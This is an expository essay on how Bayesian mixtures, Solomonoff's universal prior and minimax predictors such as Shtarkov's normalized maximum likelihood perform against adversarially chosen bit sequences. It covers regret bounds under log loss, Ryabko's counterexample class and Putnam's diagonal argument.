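# How Bayesian and simplicity-based priors fare against adversarially chosen environments

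## Predictors, simplicity priors and three kinds of guarantee

A Bayesian predictor starts with a degree of belief in each of a set of hypotheses, and these starting beliefs are called the prior. It combines the hypotheses' forecasts in proportion to its belief in each, then shifts belief towards those that gave high probability to what happened. A simplicity prior formalises Occam's razor by favouring hypotheses with short descriptions. Learning theorists have proved strong guarantees for such predictors, many of which assume that one of the hypotheses is true. In an adversarially chosen environment, an opponent picks the data because the predictor does badly on them. How far the guarantees still hold there depends on what the opponent may choose and how performance is measured.

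A guessing game from the 1950s shows the difficulty. A person picks left or right, and a machine secretly guesses which. The machine scores if it guessed correctly; otherwise the person scores. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described such a machine in a 1953 memo (quoted in Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953*, 2023). The machine sorted play into eight situations, according to whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and had switched sides in between. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, rebuilt it in software, with two bits of memory per situation to record whether the player had stayed or switched the last two times that situation arose. If the player had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted a repeat. If not, it guessed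 at random.

With this crude preference for simple patterns, the machine beat everyone who played it except Shannon. He ran its program in his head, worked out its next guess and did the opposite, as the science writer William Poundstone recounts in Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014). In rounds where the machine guessed at random, however, knowing its program didn't help, and even Shannon could expect only to break even.

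### Bayesian mixtures

In the mathematical version of the game, bits arrive one at a time, and a predictor issues a forecast before each one. A predictor is a rule that maps the bits seen so far to a probability for the next bit. The environment produces the bits, and it can be a fixed sequence, a random source, or an opponent who reacts to the forecasts. A hypothesis is a probability measure μ that assigns a probability μ(x) to every finite string x, with 1 for the empty string and μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x). Its forecast for the bit b after the string x is μ(xb)/μ(x).

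Take a list of hypotheses μ₁, μ₂, … and give them positive weights w₁, w₂, … that sum to at most 1. The Bayesian mixture is

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + …

and its forecast for b after x is ξ(xb)/ξ(x). One gets the same number by averaging the hypotheses' own forecasts with their posterior weights, wᵢμᵢ(x)/ξ(x), which grow or shrink as the data favour or count against each hypothesis.

Suppose the three hypotheses are that every bit is 1 (weight 1/2), that the bits alternate starting with 1 (weight 1/4), and that the bits are fair coin tosses (weight 1/4). The string 11 rules out the alternating hypothesis. The posterior weight is then 8/9 for "every bit is 1" and 1/9 for the coin, so the mixture gives another 1 a probability of 17/18. An opponent who knows the prior now plays 0, which leaves only the coin hypothesis. The mixture then gives every later bit a probability of 1/2, whatever regularities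 the opponent puts into the data.

Since no term in the sum is negative, ξ(x) ≥ wᵢμᵢ(x) for every string x and every hypothesis on the list. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, call this property dominance and consider it the most important property of a mixture. For the string 110 and the coin hypothesis, the two sides are equal, because the string's probability under the mixture is 1/32, which is the coin's weight of 1/4 times the coin's probability of 1/8.

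Log loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the bit that occurred, so a forecast of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit and a confident mistake gives a large loss. On 110, the mixture's losses are about 0.19, 0.64 and 4.17 bits, 5 in total. Yes-or-no loss, also called 0-1 loss, is the number of wrong guesses when the predictor must name each next bit. Under either measure, regret is the predictor's total loss minus that of a stated comparator. The coin hypothesis has a log loss of 3 bits on 110, so the mixture's regret against it is 2 bits. That equals log₂(1/w) for the coin's weight w = 1/4, the largest regret against the coin that dominance allows on any sequence.

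### The universal prior

A simplicity prior gives more weight to hypotheses with lower Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on a fixed universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can imitate any other. Likewise, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that specifies the hypothesis μ. The prior gives μ a weight of about 2^−K(μ). A hypothesis that takes ten bits to specify gets a weight of roughly one in a thousand, and every ten bits more divide the weight by about another thousand. The programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of all the numbers 2^−K at or below 1 so that they can serve as weights.

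Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to apply this to everything a computer can generate, and Leonid Levin later made the construction rigorous. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that a universal machine's output begins with x when its program is chosen by coin flips. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^−ℓ, so short programs contribute most. Up to a constant factor, M is also the mixture of all the machine's possible output distributions with weights 2^−K.

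Some programs print a few bits and then never print another, so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x). A function that allows this shortfall is called a semimeasure. The hypothesis class includes such functions because no program can list every computable hypothesis that has no shortfall without also listing some that have one. Longer computation approximates M more closely from below, but no program can compute M's forecasts. If one could, another program could use those forecasts to compute a sequence whose next bit is always the one rated less likely. This is impossible because M learns every computable sequence, and it would never learn that one.

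### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that a mixture's total expected error is finite when the data come from one of its hypotheses, a computable measure μ with weight w. The error in each round is the sum, over the two possible next bits, of the squared difference between the mixture's probability and μ's. The total over infinitely many rounds, averaged over the histories that μ generates, is at most ln(1/w). For the universal prior, this bound is K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant.

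*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) sets out the ingredients of the proof. By dominance, μ(x)/ξ(x) is at most 1/w, so its logarithm is at most log₂(1/w). The average of this logarithm under μ, over strings of n bits, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of ξ from μ, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The divergence is therefore also at most log₂(1/w). The chain rule for KL divergence splits it into a sum of expected divergences, one per round. In each round, the squared error is at most ln 2 times the divergence in bits, so the total expected squared error is at most ln 2 × log₂(1/w) = ln(1/w). This bound does not depend on n, so it also holds for an infinite future.

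Because the total is finite, the mixture's forecasts converge to μ's with μ-probability 1. If μ has weight 2^−100, the total squared error is at most about 69 in expectation. A round in which the forecast is off by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the total, so the expected number of rounds with an error of at least 0.1 is below 3,500.

When μ is a single computable sequence, the limit applies to the sum, over all times, of how far the predictor's probability for the correct next symbol falls short of 1. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, add that the shortfall at time t is below 1/t for all but a vanishing fraction of times. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* shows that when the universal predictor makes yes-or-no guesses, it makes finitely many errors on any computable sequence. In noisy environments, even a predictor that knows μ never stops making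 errors. If that predictor has made E errors, the universal predictor has made on the order of √E more.

All of this holds in expectation under μ, which is an average over histories weighted by μ's probabilities, and an opponent who picks bits to cause trouble is not sampling from μ. Chernov and colleagues point out that even on some sequences that pass every computable test of randomness for μ, the universal predictor's forecasts keep oscillating around the true probabilities. The set of such sequences has probability zero under μ, but this is reassuring only if the data are sampled from μ.

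The theorem also limits the total error without fixing when the errors occur. For independent draws from one fixed distribution, the typical error after n observations is of order 1/√n. For the universal prior, Chernov and colleagues explain that the class is too broad to allow any useful statement about the error at a particular moment. For example, a short program can produce 10^100 zeros followed by ones forever, so the total error on that sequence is small. But once the predictor has learned to expect zeros, nearly all the remaining error occurs at the switch, when it is almost certain of another zero. Someone who cares about only one round, and can choose which, can therefore pick one with a large error without violating the theorem's bound.

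The limit can also be very loose. Chernov and colleagues give the example of a stream that repeats the same random-looking picture, with each 512 by 512 pixel picture counted as one symbol. The picture's complexity is about 6.3 million bits, so the theorem allows a total error in the millions, although any sensible predictor would expect the same picture again after seeing it a few times. They propose a limit on future error based on the complexity of μ given the data so far, plus a term for the length of those data. In this example, the new limit is close to zero after one picture.

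### The choice of machine

The complexity K depends on the choice of universal machine. By the invariance theorem, an object's complexities on two machines differ by at most a constant c, roughly the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. The weights therefore differ by a factor of up to 2^c, and the bound on total error changes by up to c ln 2. For a fixed pair of machines, the effect on the bound per bit shrinks as the data grow.

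However, no single bound on c holds for all pairs of machines. One can build a universal machine on which "a thousand zeros, then ones" has a very short program and "zeros forever" needs a very long one. Anyone predicting with that machine will confidently expect the switch. In *Solomonoff Induction*, a critical survey of the theory, Sterkenburg (2026) stresses that for any given sequence, the ratio between the probabilities two machines assign it "can be literally anything".

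Defenders reply that, with probability 1, all universal priors converge to the same forecasts on data from a computable source. This is true, but it doesn't guarantee that their forecasts agree on any particular stretch of data. Sterkenburg also notes that two computable approximations, the only kind anyone could actually run, need not converge to the same forecasts.

Sterkenburg goes further and doubts that simplicity contributes anything to the theory. The proof above needs only that μ has positive weight, so with any other positive weights in place of 2^−K the forecasts still converge, though the bound on total error changes. Sterkenburg seems right about eventual convergence, but the weights still affect the size of the bound. Infinitely many positive weights with a finite sum must become arbitrarily small, so the bound must be very large for some hypotheses. A simplicity prior determines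 which ones, and an opponent who knows the prior can therefore identify them.

### What a guarantee can promise

Solomonoff's theorem covers the realizable case, in which the true environment is one of the hypotheses. Otherwise the problem is unrealizable and the model is misspecified. An oblivious opponent fixes all the data in advance, while an adaptive one chooses each bit after seeing the earlier forecasts. The two are equally dangerous to a deterministic predictor, because an oblivious opponent who has the program can run it ahead of time and write down the bits an adaptive opponent would have chosen. The difference can matter when the predictor randomises its guesses.

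*Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) distinguishes two requirements for a predictor meant to work everywhere. One is reliability, which means predicting nearly as well as if one knew the mechanism behind the data, whatever that mechanism is. Solomonoff's theorem guarantees this in expectation when the data come from a hypothesis in the class. It does not cover mechanisms outside the class, or an observed sequence that the true mechanism would almost never produce.

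Optimality means doing nearly as well as any rival predictor on every sequence, with no assumption about where the data came from. The guarantee limits regret against a comparator. Learning theorists call a predictor no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee holds against an opponent, but if every hypothesis in the class does badly, the predictor may do just as badly and still have no regret. Low regret also doesn't ensure convergence. Sterkenburg points out that a mixture can fail to converge to the correct bits on a sequence where one of its members does converge to them.

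A minimax guarantee is the smallest worst-case loss or regret that any predictor can achieve. For total log loss on bits, the predictor that achieves it forecasts 1/2 in every round and loses exactly one bit per round. No predictor can guarantee a smaller loss, because an opponent can always choose a bit to which the predictor gave probability 1/2 or less. However, the minimax predictor doesn't learn from the data, so it still forecasts 1/2 after a million zeros in a row.

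Minimising worst-case regret usually gives a more useful predictor, because it must do well whenever some member of the class does. But the class must be limited in size. If it contains every computable predictor, then for each n-bit string, some member forecasts it perfectly, while any given predictor must assign some n-bit string a probability of at most 2^−n. Worst-case regret over n rounds is therefore at least n bits, and always forecasting 1/2 is again optimal. A prior avoids this by allowing only small regret against hypotheses with large weights and larger regret against the rest.

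## A sequence chosen by an opponent and scored by log loss

Bayesian prediction holds up best against an opponent when the score is log loss. A mixture's regret against any hypothesis on its list then stays below a fixed number of bits on every sequence, whoever chose it. The proof takes three lines:

1. The probability a predictor gives to a whole string x is the product of the probabilities it gave to the successive bits, so its total log loss on x is −log₂ of that probability.
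2. The mixture's regret against hypothesis i is therefore log₂(μᵢ(x)/ξ(x)).
3. By dominance, ξ(x) ≥ wᵢμᵢ(x), so the regret is at most log₂(1/wᵢ).

This bound holds for every string, whereas Solomonoff's convergence theorem averages over histories. The bound therefore applies even when an adaptive opponent reacts to every forecast, because the reactions still produce some string. Sterkenburg uses this argument to state precisely in what sense a mixture is optimal.

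The posterior weight of hypothesis i is wᵢμᵢ(x)/ξ(x), so the regret against i equals the logarithm of the factor by which that weight has grown. Whenever the opponent plays a bit that i forecast better than the mixture did, i gains weight and the mixture's later forecasts move towards i's. The weight can never exceed 1, so it can grow by a factor of at most 1/wᵢ, and the opponent cannot push the regret above log(1/wᵢ).

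Under a simplicity prior, wᵢ is about 2^−K(i), so the regret is at most about K(i) bits. For a hypothesis that takes 100 bits to specify, the regret over a million rounds is at most about 0.0001 bits per round. With N hypotheses of equal weight, the bound is log₂ N. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* uses the example of nine coins with biases 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, where the bound is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, however long the sequence. If the list of hypotheses is infinite, the weights shrink towards zero, so no single finite bound holds for every hypothesis.

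The proof depends on log loss, under which only the probability of the whole string matters, and it doesn't carry over to yes-or-no guesses.

### A hundred ones in a row

Now let the class contain every coin with a constant bias θ (its probability of landing 1) from 0 to 1. The opponent plays 100 ones. The best coin in hindsight always lands 1 and has zero loss, so a predictor's regret equals its total loss.

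The three-line bound doesn't help here, because a prior spread smoothly over the interval gives no single coin positive weight. Predicting with the best coin so far also fails, because after a single 1 that coin assigns probability 1 to another 1, and an opponent who then plays 0 causes an infinite loss.

Laplace used a uniform prior over θ. After k ones in n bits, the resulting mixture gives the next bit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2019) recounts that Laplace applied this rule to whether the sun will rise tomorrow. For a sequence of 100 ones, the forecasts are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 100/101. Their product is 1/101, so the total loss is log₂ 101, or 6.66 bits.

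The Krichevsky–Trofimov predictor adds a half instead of one to each count and forecasts (k + 1/2)/(n + 1). *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) notes that it is also a Bayesian mixture, with the prior density 1/(π√(θ(1−θ))). This density is highest near 0 and 1, so it gives heavily biased coins more weight than Laplace's prior does. On 100 ones, the predictor loses 4.15 bits.

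A third predictor, devised by Yuri Shtarkov, minimises the worst-case regret. Its regret is 3.72 bits on every sequence of 100 bits, including 100 ones. The table gives each predictor's regret, in bits, against the best coin in hindsight.

| Predictor | 100 ones | 50 ones and 50 zeros, in any order | Worst case over 10,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 6.66 | 3.01 | 13.29 |
| Krichevsky–Trofimov | 4.15 | 3.65 | 7.47 |
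| Shtarkov | 3.72 | 3.72 | 6.98 |

A constant sequence is the worst case for both Bayesian predictors. An opponent who knows the predictor uses Laplace's rule should therefore play all ones or all zeros. Against Shtarkov's predictor, every sequence gives the same regret.

Regret on the sequence of 100 ones can be lower than 3.72 bits. A prior that puts half its weight on the coin that always lands 1 has a regret of at most one bit on that sequence. But if it spreads the other half as before, its regret on any sequence that contains a zero is one bit higher. A simplicity prior makes the same kind of trade across all its hypotheses, with lower regret on sequences that simple hypotheses predict well and higher regret on others.

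### Normalized maximum likelihood

Two rounds are enough to show why some regret is unavoidable and how Shtarkov's predictor spreads it across the strings. The best coin in hindsight for the string 11 gives it a probability of 1, and the best coin for 00 does the same. For 01 and 10, the best coin is fair and gives each a probability of 1/4. These probabilities add up to 2.5, but a predictor's probabilities for the four strings can add up to at most 1, so any predictor must give at least one string a lower probability than the best coin does.

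Shtarkov's solution, published in 1987, divides each number by the total. The strings 11 and 00 get probability 0.4 each, and 01 and 10 get 0.1 each. All four probabilities are 2.5 times smaller than the original numbers, so the regret is 1.32 bits for every string. The predictor gives each value of the first bit probability 1/2, then gives a repetition of that bit probability 0.8, compared with 0.75 for Krichevsky–Trofimov and 0.67 for Laplace.

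Let m(x) be the highest probability that any hypothesis in the class gives to x, and let S be the sum of m(x) over all strings of length n. The normalized maximum likelihood predictor gives x the probability m(x)/S, so its regret is log₂ S on every string. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) gives a short proof that no predictor has a lower worst-case regret. For any distribution q, the largest ratio m(x)/q(x) is at least the sum of m(x) divided by the sum of q(x), which is at least S because the values of q(x) add up to at most 1.

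For coins and 100 bits, S is about 13.2. The tutorial on minimum description length interprets S as roughly the number of hypotheses one can distinguish with data of this length. A hundred tosses are too few to distinguish a bias of 0.50 from one of 0.51, so the infinitely many possible biases amount to about 13 distinguishable ones. The regret is log₂ 13.2, or 3.72 bits.

A practical drawback of the method is that its forecasts depend on how long the game will last. In a two-round game, the forecast probability that the second bit repeats the first is 0.8, but in a three-round game it is 31/39, or about 0.795. Computing the forecasts directly can also require summing over every possible continuation of the data.

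### Why a Bayesian prior nearly matches it

The same idea of distinguishable coins explains why the Krichevsky–Trofimov prior comes so close. After n bits, the data can't distinguish coins whose biases differ by much less than √(θ(1−θ)/n), so a mixture effectively gives the best coin the prior weight of all the coins within a window of about that width. The window is narrow near 0 and 1, so a uniform prior puts little weight in it there, and Laplace's rule has large regret on nearly constant sequences. The Krichevsky–Trofimov prior has density proportional to 1/√(θ(1−θ)), which gives every window about the same weight.

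Statisticians call a prior constructed in this way a Jeffreys prior. Its density is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the data distinguish a parameter value from its neighbours. For a coin, the Fisher information is 1/(θ(1−θ)). Takeuchi and Barron (2024), in *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures*, give the minimax regret for a smooth family with d parameters as approximately

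(d/2) log₂(n/2π) + log₂ C,

where C is the integral of the square root of the Fisher information (of its determinant, if there are several parameters). For coins, d is 1 and C is π, so the formula gives 3.65 bits at n = 100. The leading term is half of log₂ n, because the windows shrink in proportion to 1/√n. Four times as many rounds cost one more bit. Laplace's worst case grows twice as fast, as log₂ n. The same factor of two appears when a coin really does generate the data: according to *Applications of Universal Source Coding to Statistical Analysis of Time Series* (2008), the bound on Krichevsky's average error is half of Laplace's, and no predictor can improve on its leading term.

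The window argument fails when the data are all or nearly all the same, and the Krichevsky–Trofimov predictor loses about half a bit more on constant sequences than on more evenly mixed ones. Takeuchi and Barron remove this excess, in the limit of long sequences, by putting extra prior weight near 0 and 1. Without such a correction, the predictor's worst-case regret is 11 per cent above the minimum for sequences of 100 bits and still 7 per cent above for 10,000. *Alpha-NML Universal Predictors* (2022) also reports that this percentage falls very slowly.

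For coin flips, a Bayesian mixture can come even closer to Shtarkov's predictor. Barron, Roos and Watanabe (2014), in *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation*, searched for priors on finitely many biases that would reproduce Shtarkov's probabilities. In the cases they computed, Shtarkov's predictor never gave a sequence a probability more than 0.1 per cent higher than the mixture did. The prior has to change with the number of rounds, so a forecaster who uses it is choosing beliefs to suit the length of the game.

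For other classes, matching the minimax predictor exactly may require negative weights, which a prior cannot have. Barron and colleagues give an example with one observation, three possible outcomes and three hypotheses, whose probabilities are (1/2, 1/2, 0), (0, 1/2, 1/2) and (2/7, 3/7, 2/7). The minimax predictor gives each outcome probability 1/3, and the only weights that produce this are −2/3, −2/3 and 7/3. The best prior puts all its weight on the third hypothesis and has a worst-case regret of 0.81 bits, compared with 0.58 for the minimax predictor. Takeuchi and Barron found that for many smooth families, no prior confined to the family reaches the minimax value even in the limit. They close the gap by giving a little weight to distributions outside the family.

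### What low regret leaves open

An opponent who knows that the class contains only coins can alternate 0 and 1. Over 100 rounds, the best coin is the fair one, which loses 100 bits. The Krichevsky–Trofimov predictor loses 103.65 bits, so its regret is only 3.65 bits, but it misses an obvious pattern. Adding the alternating sequence to the class would fix this case, but the opponent could then switch to a pattern that is still missing.

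Suppose the opponent always plays the bit that the mixture considers less likely, so the mixture loses at least one bit per round. By the regret bound, a hypothesis of weight w then loses at least n − log₂(1/w) bits over n rounds. The opponent can therefore make the mixture do badly only by choosing data that every hypothesis with appreciable weight also predicts badly.

A predictor with the best worst-case regret does not necessarily do best on milder data. *Sequential prediction under log-loss and misspecification* (2021) shows that both Shtarkov's predictor and the Jeffreys mixture can be suboptimal when the data are independent draws from a source outside the model.

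The natural remedy for missing patterns is to include every pattern a computer can generate. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, analyse the universal prior, which does this, and explicitly allow an adversary to choose the data. They also give the universal machine access to a store of background information, such as a snapshot of the internet, so that a program can be short by referring to information already in the store.

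Their theorem bounds this predictor's regret relative to a rival that runs on some code p. On every finite observation sequence x, the regret is at most the algorithmic information that p contains about x, plus a constant that depends only on the machine. This information is the number of bits by which access to p, in addition to the background store, shortens the description of x. The length of a description here is −log₂ of the probability that the universal predictor gives to x. The proof again uses dominance, because a universal predictor with access to p dominates the rival that p defines.

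This bound is stronger than one based on the rival's complexity. If a rival's code includes infinitely many random bits unrelated to the data, its complexity is infinite and the bound of K bits is useless. But the code contains almost no information about x, so the new bound is small. At the other extreme, if an opponent writes down a million random-looking bits and gives the list to the rival, the rival loses nothing and the universal predictor loses about a million bits. The theorem allows for a regret of that size.

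Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create information about the data that it didn't start with. They conclude that a rival can substantially outpredict the universal predictor only if someone has built additional information about the data into the rival. The universal predictor therefore can't fall far behind a rival that lacks such information, but this offers limited protection against the opponent, because every predictor without the list still loses about a bit per round on the million random-looking bits.

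### A class on which every prior fails

The coin class is uncountable, yet a mixture over it has low regret because coins with similar biases make nearly the same forecasts, so prior weight on one also helps the mixture match the others. *Things Bayes can't do* (Ryabko, 2016) constructs an uncountable class in which weight on one member does not help the mixture match another.

The data consist of the symbols 0, 1 and 2. A coin produces 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 with probability 2/3, and β is its probability measure. An infinite sequence of 0s and 1s is called typical if its proportion of 1s converges to 1/3 at a certain rate, slow enough that the coin produces a typical sequence with probability 1. For each typical sequence s, the class contains one hypothesis, μₛ. As long as the data match s, μₛ gives the same forecasts as β. After the first mismatch, it assigns probability 1 to the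 symbol 2 at every step.

Suppose the opponent plays a typical sequence s. The best member of the class is μₛ. Although μₛ was designed around s, its forecasts on s are the same as the coin's, so its average loss is the coin's entropy, (1/3) log₂ 3 + (2/3) log₂(3/2), or 0.92 bits per round.

A single predictor can match this. Ryabko averages three measures: the coin β, uniform guessing among the three symbols, and a mixture of all the sequences that end in 2s forever. By dominance, the average loses at most log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits more than the coin in total over any typical sequence. It includes the sequences ending in 2s because some members of the class eventually predict them perfectly, and it includes uniform guessing to keep the loss finite on everything else. Its regret per round against every member of the class tends to zero, whatever the data.

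Now consider a Bayesian with any prior W on the class. While the opponent plays s, each member whose own sequence departed from s in an earlier round has since given probability 0 to something that happened, so it contributes nothing. All the others give the data exactly the coin's probability. The mixture's probability for the first n symbols is therefore

β(x₁…xₙ) × W(x₁…xₙ₋₁),

where the second factor is the total prior weight of the members whose sequences begin with x₁…xₙ₋₁. The loss is the sum of two terms, one for each factor.

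The first term is the coin's own loss, about 0.92 bits per round. To bound the second term, we can use the fact that the coin spreads its probability over roughly 2^(0.92n) strings of length n. The prior has a total weight of 1 to divide among them, so a string the coin is likely to produce generally can't get a weight much above 2^(−0.92n). More exactly, over strings drawn from β, the average of log₂(1/W) is at least the entropy of β on strings of length n, because KL divergence is never negative. That term therefore adds at least about 0.92 bits per round, for a total of at least about 1.84.

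Over 1,000 rounds, then, every prior on the class leads to an average loss of at least about 1,837 bits, where 918 is achievable. Giving each of the three symbols a probability of 1/3 in every round would lose only 1,585 bits. The opponent can choose the sequence by tossing the coin, without knowing the prior, because the bound holds on average over the coin's sequences.

The members of this class predict a 2 with certainty after one disagreement, which could seem unreasonably extreme. Ryabko addresses this by averaging each of them with uniform guessing. This caps the loss at about 1.58 bits per round, but the gap remains two-thirds of a bit per round, however long the sequence runs.

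The coin β is itself a Bayesian mixture, over a different class in which each hypothesis predicts one typical sequence with certainty, so this result does not show that Bayesian updating is at fault. Ryabko also expects non-Bayesian ways of combining the original hypotheses, such as the minimum description length principle, to fail on this example, because they all subtract something from each hypothesis's score, while a good predictor here would have to "boost the likelihood, rather than attach a penalty". The universal prior escapes the counterexample for the same reason as Ryabko's own predictor. It includes the coin as a separate hypothesis, with a short description, so it loses only a constant number of bits more than the coin.

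### When some prior does work

No countable class can behave like this. If the k-th hypothesis on a list has weight 1/(k(k+1)), the three-line bound limits the regret against it to log₂(k(k+1)) bits, which is about 20 bits for the thousandth hypothesis. This limit does not grow with the number of rounds, so the regret per round goes to zero on any data.

Ryabko's 2019 book gives a sufficient condition for a mixture to have vanishing regret per round against an uncountable class. There must be a single countable list of predictors such that, for each member of the class and any margin, however small, some predictor on the list matches the member's loss to within that margin per round on any long enough sequence. A mixture over the list then has vanishing regret per round. The book applies this to all finite-memory sources, where the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on some fixed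 number of previous symbols.

In *Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm*, Wu, Heidari and colleagues (2022) replace the original class of forecasters with a finite set of stand-ins for a fixed number of rounds T. For any member of the class and any sequence of inputs, some stand-in stays within α of that member's forecast in every round. They then move all the stand-ins' forecasts slightly away from 0 and 1, which limits the loss from any single surprise, and apply ordinary Bayesian updating with equal prior weights on the stand-ins, which need not belong to the original class. The regret is at most 2αT plus the natural logarithm of the number of stand-ins, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). With 10,000 rounds and α = 0.001, the approximation adds at most 29 bits of regret.

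For some classes of sources, no predictor, Bayesian or not, can match the best source's loss per round on every sequence. Ryabko's book shows this for the class of all stationary sources, those whose statistics don't change over time. For each binary sequence, one can construct a stationary source that loses only 0.58 bits per round on it, but every predictor loses at least one bit per round on some binary sequence.

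The result is different in the realizable case, when a member of the class generates the data. Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, proved that for any class and any predictor, some mixture of countably many members of the class does at least as well in long-run average loss, whichever member is the source. The later book adds a finite-time bound, under which some mixture's expected loss over n rounds exceeds the predictor's by at most 8 log₂ n bits plus a much smaller term. For a million rounds, the main term is about 160 bits.

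The hypotheses in the class built from the biased coin are useless for predicting an arbitrary sequence, but they are easy to learn when one of them generates the data. If μₛ is the source, each round has at least a one in three chance of departing from s, after which only 2s follow. A mixture of countably many members soon learns to predict the 2s, provided the members are chosen so that every finite string of 0s and 1s begins at least one of their sequences.

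In an intermediate case, the source may lie outside the class, but some member's average error on it tends to zero. If one predictor's average error tends to zero on every such source, some mixture over the class achieves this too. This result does not cover the typical sequences, because even the best member keeps losing 0.92 bits per round on them.

Ryabko advises choosing a class large enough to contain the source, even if the loss then never vanishes. This works in the example, where a prior over the typical sequences themselves can achieve 0.92 bits per round, the best possible guarantee for them. The advice is less useful when nothing is known about the opponent, because only the class of all sequences is then certain to contain the source. For bits, no forecaster has a better guarantee on that class than one that always forecasts 1/2.

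## A sequence computed from the predictor's own forecasts

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no predictor that is itself a computer program can improve on the guarantee of always forecasting 1/2, even against an opponent limited to sequences that a program can generate, each of which has a pattern to learn.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam's target was Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a project to find a formula for how strongly a body of observations confirms a prediction. As Sterkenburg explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam put two conditions on such a formula. It must eventually detect every computable pattern, so that the probability it gives to the correct next bit rises above 1/2 and stays there. It must also be computable. No formula meets both conditions, because anyone who has a computable predictor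 can construct a sequence that it never learns:

1. Run the predictor on the bits so far to get its probability for a 1.
2. If that probability is below 1/2, output 1. Otherwise output 0.
3. Add the new bit to the sequence and start again.

The predictor gives every bit of this sequence a probability of at most 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit per round. Yet the sequence is computable, and another predictor forecasts it perfectly. The program that generates the sequence consists of the first predictor's code and a short loop, so it is only a fixed number of bits longer than that code.

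Against Laplace's rule, the steps produce 010101…. The rule's forecasts for a 1 are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, and the opponent plays 0 when the forecast is exactly 1/2 and 1 when it is lower. Over 100 rounds the rule loses 103 bits, even though the sequence follows a very simple pattern.

A program can only approximate some predictors' forecasts, so the opponent may be unable to tell whether a forecast is exactly 1/2. This hardly matters, because an estimate accurate to 0.001 is enough to find a bit to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most 0.501. The predictor's loss on that bit is at least 0.997 bits, and the opponent can use more accurate estimates as the game goes on.

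One of Putnam's examples of a pattern was a law that objects in prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap answered that no physicist would take such a law seriously. He wanted to cover only laws in which each observation depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. This restriction may be sensible in physics, but an opponent who knows about it can choose a pattern it excludes.

Putnam thought that scientists escape the argument because they accept the first proposed hypothesis that still fits the data, and so will settle on any true computable hypothesis that somebody proposes. Sterkenburg, following earlier critics, replies that the difficulty then lies in producing the list of proposals, because no program can generate a list of all the computable hypotheses. If scientists may be given such a list, a Bayesian may be given it too, and can learn just as much by using a mixture over it.

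### How the universal predictor escapes

The universal predictor loses little on a sequence constructed from some other predictor. If that other predictor has complexity K, the sequence has a program of at most K + c bits for some constant c. By dominance, the universal predictor's total log loss on the infinite sequence is at most about K + c bits. Over a million rounds, a predictor with a 5,000-bit program loses at least a million bits on its own diagonal sequence, while the universal predictor loses at most about 5,000 + c bits.

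The opponent can't apply the same steps to the universal predictor, because no program can carry out step 1. The universal predictor therefore meets Putnam's first condition by failing the second. Sterkenburg considers whether it meets a weaker version of the second. The universal prior M is a semi-computable semimeasure, meaning that a program can approximate its values from below, with bounds that rise towards them. Its regret against each of the other semi-computable semimeasures stays below a constant. If all of these semimeasures counted as prediction methods, M would do nearly as well as any other method on every sequence.

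However, a forecast is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x). Rising lower bounds on the numerator and the denominator give no lower bound on the ratio, because a better estimate of the denominator can lower the estimated ratio. Sterkenburg proves by contradiction that the forecasts are not semi-computable, constructing a sequence of ones broken by occasional zeros.

The opponent computes rising lower bounds on the forecast for another 1 after runs of 0, 1, 2, … ones, working on all the runs in parallel until one of the bounds exceeds 1/2. This must happen eventually, because the universal predictor learns the sequence of all ones. The opponent outputs that run, followed by a 0. It then searches in the same way for a run of ones to put after the 0, and this search also succeeds, because the bits so far followed by ones forever are also a computable sequence. Repeating this produces a computable sequence with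 infinitely many zeros, each of which had a forecast below 1/2 and so added more than one bit of loss. But the universal predictor's total loss on any computable sequence is finite, so the supposition was false.

Putnam's steps would fail here because lower bounds on a forecast cannot show that it is below 1/2. The opponent in this proof only needs to detect when the forecast for a 1 has become high, which lower bounds can show.

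A program can produce estimates of each forecast that eventually converge, but with no indication of how accurate the current estimate is. Even if every predictor of this kind counts as a method, none of them is universal. An opponent who can tell which programs halt can apply Putnam's steps to any of them and produce a sequence that another predictor of the same kind could learn. The same happens at every higher level of incomputability. Sterkenburg concludes that no prediction method can be universal.

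### The universal prior as a gold standard

Defenders of the universal prior accept that nobody can compute it and treat it as an ideal. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that it could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'". One can approximate it by limiting the length and running time of the programs, and higher limits give a closer approximation. A LessWrong discussion, *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg*, adds that people whose reasoning is computable can't beat the universal predictor's total log loss by more than a constant, even if the universe is not computable.

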